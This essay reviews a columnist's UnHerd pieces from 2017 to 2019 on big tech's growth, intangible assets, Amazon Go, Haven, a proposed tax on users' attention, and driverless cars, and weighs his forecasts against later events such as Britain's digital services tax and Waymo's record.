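If firms hire fewer beginners, they may run short of experienced staff in ten years, which would give them more reason to automate. This would be the vicious circle Franklin describes in his trucking column, except that employers would have started it.

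## The columns on technology companies, driverless cars and government

Franklin expected automation to transform the economy, but he was less sure that the biggest technology companies would be the ones to do it. UnHerd published his columns "Is it all over for the big tech companies?" on 5 February 2019 and "You are the next tech revolution" on 12 February.

### The plateau of 2019

Franklin conceded that UnHerd had never underplayed the power of Big Tech. Based on an Atlantic article by Derek Thompson, he then offered what he called a counter-narrative in which the big technology companies were exhausting their potential. Apple and Amazon had each passed a market value of $1 trillion in 2018 and then dropped below it. The price-earnings ratios of Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Netflix and Google had fallen by more than 60% in two years.

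That last figure is less gloomy than it sounds. A price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by yearly profit per share, so it can fall because investors lose confidence or because profits grow faster than the share price. If the price stays the same and profits rise to two and a half times their previous level, the ratio falls by 60%. Franklin noted that Facebook had just reported record profits.

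His explanation was that each company had risen by mastering one field: Google search, Amazon online retail, Facebook social media and Apple the expensive smartphone. A company that has nearly perfected its product, or saturated its market, has few good ways to keep growing. It can add minor features, try difficult countries such as China, or hire lobbyists to hold off regulators. In *Big Tech are the new Soviets*, Varoufakis (2025) summarises the economist Joseph Schumpeter's older theory that monopolies grow flabby and complacent until an upstart brings them down, as Toyota did to General Motors. Franklin's explanation differs in that the companies could stall without any upstart.

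He also doubted that the personal data they had collected would open up every other market to them. The obvious market they had captured was advertising, which Thompson put at no more than about 3% of American GDP. Online shopping, at $500 billion a year, was no bigger than spending at petrol stations. Franklin wondered whether stories of Silicon Valley's omnipotence were a publicity campaign to push up share prices. Still, 3% of American GDP is a lot of money, about $600 billion in 2018.

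The forecast was partly right. Apple's iPhone sales rose from about $165 billion in its 2018 financial year to about $210 billion in 2025, which is almost no growth after inflation. But Google's advertising revenue more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, so search had not reached a plateau. Share prices also recovered quickly. The blog post *Is the big tech era ending?* (2021) recorded all-time highs less than three years after the column. At the end of 2025, Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were each worth more than $3.5 trillion, and Amazon was worth more than $2 trillion.

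Franklin mistakenly identified each company with its best-known product. He described Amazon as an online retailer with "other irons in the fire", yet in 2018 it already made more than half its operating profit from renting out computing power. AI has since increased demand for that computing power. Google has also found a new mass product in its Gemini chatbot app, which has hundreds of millions of monthly users. OpenAI is the kind of upstart Schumpeter described, but so far Google has grown alongside it.

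Franklin also gave cars as an example of a market the tech giants might never control. He wrote that if cars did become automated, there was "no guarantee" that an existing tech giant would lead the market. Alphabet owns Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis.

### How the leaders pull away

A year earlier Franklin had made the same companies sound almost unstoppable. UnHerd published his "Watch out, tech companies – your free pass is about to expire!" on 27 September 2017 and "What government can do about the winner-takes-all economy" on 7 February 2018. In other columns he looked for the sources of the companies' power.

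An undated UnHerd column on slow growth and the dominance of market leaders, apparently also by Franklin, gives the most general explanation. It draws on the economists Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake, who study intangible assets such as software, research, design and brands. By 2013 the major developed countries were investing £1.10 in these for every £1 they put into buildings, machines and vehicles. Intangible assets favour big firms because they are cheap to reuse. Uber can serve more customers with the software it has, whereas a local taxi firm must buy another car. Intangible assets are also worth more in combination, as when Apple combines a phone's design with its app store and brand.

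A small firm can copy a large firm's ideas more easily than it can borrow its factory. Haskel and Westlake argue that this does not help the laggards catch up, because the leaders are better at absorbing other firms' ideas. *Is the big tech era ending?* describes the effect on a would-be rival, who has little reason to build a clever app if Google or Facebook will copy it and sell it at scale.

Franklin concluded that the gap between the leading firms and the rest was becoming "unbridgeable". He contrasted this with the arrival of electrical machinery, which he thought competitors could add to their existing operations. That history is doubtful, because the economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, found that American factories gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around it, which took decades. The laggards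 did eventually catch up, so today's gap could last a long time without being permanent.

It is also hard to know what a government should do about companies that lead because they are better. Franklin accepted that market leaders tend to be the most innovative and productive firms in their industries. IAI's *When the Winner Takes All* rejects the assumption that a company that has grown suddenly, like Facebook or Google, must be a dangerous monopoly in need of regulation. The International Center for Law & Economics' *What Does the Growth of Intangible Capital Mean for Competition Policy?* largely shares the diagnosis in Franklin's column but warns that simply making competition policy tougher is the wrong response to the gap. Imperial College London's *Institutions need to keep up with a changing economy* reports that Haskel and Westlake later proposed remedies including public investment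 in research, changes to competition policy, and an end to the tax system's bias towards debt. The last would help smaller firms, because banks seldom accept ideas as collateral.

### Amazon

In a column of 30 January 2018, Franklin compared Amazon to a charging elephant. The company had just opened Amazon Go, a shop in Seattle where cameras and sensors record what customers pick up and Amazon charges their accounts, so nobody needs to pay at a till. Franklin drew on *Amazon Go and the Future*, a Stratechery article by the business analyst Ben Thompson. Thompson argued that a shop must normally pay for more hours at the till as it sells more, but Amazon had paid for the software once and could use it in any number of shops. If such a system cost £100 million to develop, the cost per basket would be £10 over ten million baskets but only 10p over a billion.

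Franklin added his own idea about supply chains. Most jobs combine several tasks, and one fiddly task can stop a firm from automating the whole job. He illustrated this with meter readers, an example he used again in his review of Susskind. A company that controls the factories, warehouses, transport and shops can redesign the packaging or the delivery to eliminate the fiddly task. Amazon could therefore make itself "robot-ready" faster than a competitor that had to negotiate every change with its suppliers. This account of corporate power is more specific than the usual complaint about size, and is probably the best idea in these columns.

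Thompson suspected that within five to ten years Go stores would blanket the countries Amazon serves, and Franklin suspected he might be right. The ten years run until January 2028, but Amazon began closing Go stores in the United States in 2023, and in September 2025 it announced plans to close all 19 of its Amazon Fresh shops in Britain, where it had used the same technology. Software may be cheap to copy, but each new shop still needed premises, cameras, stock and people to fill the shelves. Franklin made this point a year after his column on Go, writing that moving into physical retail would require massive investment.

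Franklin's UnHerd column of 13 February 2018 was about a plan by Amazon, the bank JPMorgan Chase and Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway to manage health care for their American employees. Shares in drug makers and pharmacy managers fell within minutes of the announcement. Franklin compared the plan to the creation of the National Health Service, which also brought together divergent interests. He thought the companies had an advantage over the US government because they didn't have to listen to lobbyists. He left open whether Amazon could solve a problem as complex as health care.

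Haven, the healthcare venture of Amazon, JP Morgan and Berkshire Hathaway, failed and shut down after about two years. Fortune (2021) recalled that it had looked promising because it had ample money and the purchasing power of 1.2 million employees. But 1.2 million is about one American in 275, so most hospitals could do without those patients. The idea wasn't new either. A contributor to the forum thread *Amazon, JP Morgan, Berkshire Hathaway & healthcare reform* pointed out that the industrialist Henry Kaiser had contracted with hospitals, and eventually owned them, to provide care for his workers. Franklin may be right about lobbyists, but hospitals can also resist change by refusing to lower their prices.

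### The broken promise of the internet

On 26 January 2018, Franklin looked back at early online communities such as The WELL, some of whose founders were old hippies, and at the hope that people could share information freely outside the market and the state. He wrote that companies now dominated large parts of the internet and authoritarian governments controlled others. He called the result "a vast digital sewer", though he acknowledged that his own job wouldn't exist without the internet.

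Franklin quoted at length from an apology by Rick Webb, a former internet optimist. Webb argued that people had evolved to live in villages of 100 to 150, so it was insane to expect them to form a global community within a generation. Franklin saw this argument as an example of the conservatism of Edmund Burke, who distrusted revolutions and abstract reason. He distinguished it from the "free market fundamentalism" that is also called conservatism. This distinction helps to explain how a columnist with a Conservative background could be so hostile to large companies.

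Webb's argument is too broad. If people can cope only with villages, then London was also a mistake, and so was the nation state that Burke wanted to conserve. A more careful version would be about the speed of change, since cities and nations had centuries to develop the laws and manners that let people live among strangers. Franklin praised Webb's contrition but offered no remedy here.

### A tax on attention

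Franklin set out his clearest remedy in UnHerd on 17 October 2017. Google and Facebook sold a great deal of advertising in countries where they paid little corporation tax. FEPS, a centre-left European think tank, cites European Commission figures from that September, which put the average tax rate at 10.1% for a technology company and 23.2% for a conventional multinational. (The Commission's figures came from a model of hypothetical investments, so they don't measure what any real company paid.)

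Tim Worstall, writing for the website CapX, had defended the companies by arguing that a firm should pay tax where it creates value, and that most of a software platform's value lies in intellectual property developed elsewhere. He said customers no more create that value than J. K. Rowling's readers write her books. Franklin agreed about Rowling but not about Facebook. Rowling's readers pay her, whereas Facebook's users pay nothing. Facebook's customers are advertisers, and it sells them its users' attention, so Franklin considered the users unpaid co-producers.

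Franklin compared users' attention to North Sea oil. Shell and BP supplied the engineering, but the oil belonged to the nation, which taxed it under special rules and left the companies a profit. He wrote that if it was impossible to pay users individually for their attention, the state should nationalise its value and tax it in the same way.

The comparison is clever but has a weak point. An oilfield gets nothing in return for its oil, while Facebook's users get a service they would otherwise have to pay for, so the company has arguably compensated them already. The comparison would also justify a special tax on any commercial television channel, since it too gives its programmes away and sells its audience to advertisers. Franklin could reply that Facebook's users, unlike television viewers, also make the content. The Conservative MP Neil O'Brien argues this in *We need small business to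 reap the benefits from a big tech tax*, saying that when he posts a video or a song, he is helping to create the profit, so some of the tax is due in Britain.

The British government later took much the same view. In November 2017, five weeks after Franklin's column, the Treasury argued in a position paper that users' participation creates value for some digital businesses. Nothing suggests that it got the idea from him. Since April 2020, Britain has charged large search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces a digital services tax of 2% on the revenue they earn from British users.

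This tax is much lighter than the North Sea regime. A platform with £100 million of taxable revenue and a 30% profit margin pays £2 million. In 2017 oil companies paid 40% on their profits, while other companies paid 19%. An extra 21 percentage points on the platform's £30 million profit would be £6.3 million. The government taxed revenue because a multinational can shift its profits abroad more easily than its sales.

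The tax raised £358 million in its first year, and O'Brien had expected hundreds of millions. He had hoped to spend the proceeds on tax cuts for small businesses. But Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%, and Google added a 2% charge to advertisements shown in Britain, so small businesses paid some of the tax.

Competition law took longer to change. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 allows the Competition and Markets Authority to give a company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. The regulator can then set rules for that company alone and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover if it breaks them. In October 2025 the regulator gave the status to Google for search, and to Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. Because the rules apply only to named companies, the Act partly avoids the objection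 to tougher general competition policy. It doesn't do much for the laggards' productivity, which was half of the problem described in the column on intangible assets.

### Driverless cars

UnHerd published three of Franklin's columns on driverless cars in the autumn of 2017. The title of the first (13 October) was a prediction that fully automated cars would all be taxis. The other two were "We're going to ban human-operated cars. Yes, all of them" (31 October) and "Will driverless cars save our cities, or ruin them?" (15 November). In *Could we drag drivers from their cars?* (UnHerd, 2019), he quoted and refined the forecast of a ban.

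In 2017 Franklin had compared the coming struggle over human driving to American gun control, predicting that "in the next few decades" some people would cling to the steering wheel as others cling to their guns. The Truth About Cars' *Buzzfeed's Autonomous Auto Enthusiast* (2015) had already mocked a call in Vox to ban human drivers as soon as possible. Franklin's contribution was to take the backlash against a ban seriously, and it came quickly. In early 2018 the rally driver Alex Roy founded the Human Driving Association, which wanted a constitutional right to drive and had 10,000 members by the time of the second column.

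By then Franklin no longer expected a single ban. He thought governments would first require computer control in certain places, such as city centres and the streets around schools, or above certain speeds. More than a million people die on the world's roads each year, and he doubted that the public would let robots kill even a hundredth as many. In his view, cars ten or a hundred times safer than human drivers wouldn't be good enough, and "to go mainstream they will need to be thousands of times safer."

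Waymo's record doesn't support this. In the company's own published comparisons, its driverless cars are involved in roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about five times safer. With that record, they give more than half a million rides a week. That is still a tiny share of American travel, so Franklin could say that driverless cars have yet to go mainstream, but cities have accepted them at a safety standard far below the one he set.

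He was more accurate about how little the public would forgive. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said there were no injuries or collisions, then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The company has also issued several safety recalls since 2024. Mistakes by a few Waymo cars can take the whole fleet off the freeway, whereas a human driver who ignores a road closure risks, at worst, losing their own licence.

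So governments have begun to restrict driving by place, as Franklin expected, but they are restricting driverless cars rather than human drivers. Some politicians would go further. Human Progress' *Don’t Slam the Brakes on Technological Progress* quotes Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri telling a conference of American conservatives that only humans ought to drive cars and trucks. Franklin's "few decades" are far from over, but in the first of them the threatened ban has been on driverless cars.

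Britain has been slower. Philip Hammond, then chancellor, wanted fully driverless cars on the roads by 2021. The technology writer Jamie Bartlett, who had ridden more than 100 miles across Florida in a driverless truck, called this plausible in The Spectator and expected people to be a bigger obstacle than engineering. No such cars were in general use by that date. Parliament later passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires approved vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a much lower standard than "thousands of times safer". The Act makes a company responsible for how an approved vehicle drives itself, and it does not limit human driving. In 2025 the government said it expected to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with small trials of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

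Franklin's UnHerd column of 12 February 2018 discussed a less obvious effect of driverless cars, on house prices. Phil Levin of the consultancy 99mph had argued that people will put up with a longer commute if they can sleep or watch television on the way. He estimated that this would shift about $1 trillion of residential property value from the centres of 13 American cities to their suburbs. He also predicted that driverless cars would take passengers from public transport.

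Franklin accepted the first claim and disputed the second. He argued that driverless buses would be cheaper to run and could change their routes to suit demand. If cheap rides filled the roads, the authorities would have to favour vehicles that use less space per passenger. Human Transit's *Are Fully Driverless Vehicles Coming Soon?* supports him on the last point, arguing that a dense city doesn't have enough room to move its bus and train passengers into small vehicles, with or without drivers. Levin's shift to the suburbs is less certain than Franklin assumed. According to The Conversation's *Driverless vehicles could bring out the best or worst in our cities*, suburbs might spread faster while city centres also become denser, because people want different things. The freeway suspension also makes the shift less certain, since a driverless car that can't use the freeway is of little use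 to people in a distant suburb.

When a new underground line opens, nearby landowners gain without having done anything. Franklin ended the column by noting that some people want the state to capture that gain for the public. He wrote that successful driverless transport would be like opening a new line in every suburb at once. He stopped just short of recommending a tax on the gain, but such a tax would follow the same principle as his tax on Facebook, with the nation claiming a share of value that a private owner didn't create.

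### AI regulation

No column by Franklin has turned up on AI regulation, the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, or British AI policy since then. He may have written one after February 2022, when the listings of his work described earlier end. His views on taxing Facebook or automating cars don't show what he thinks about these subjects, since someone who wants to tax a company's advertising might favour strict rules for its AI models or none.
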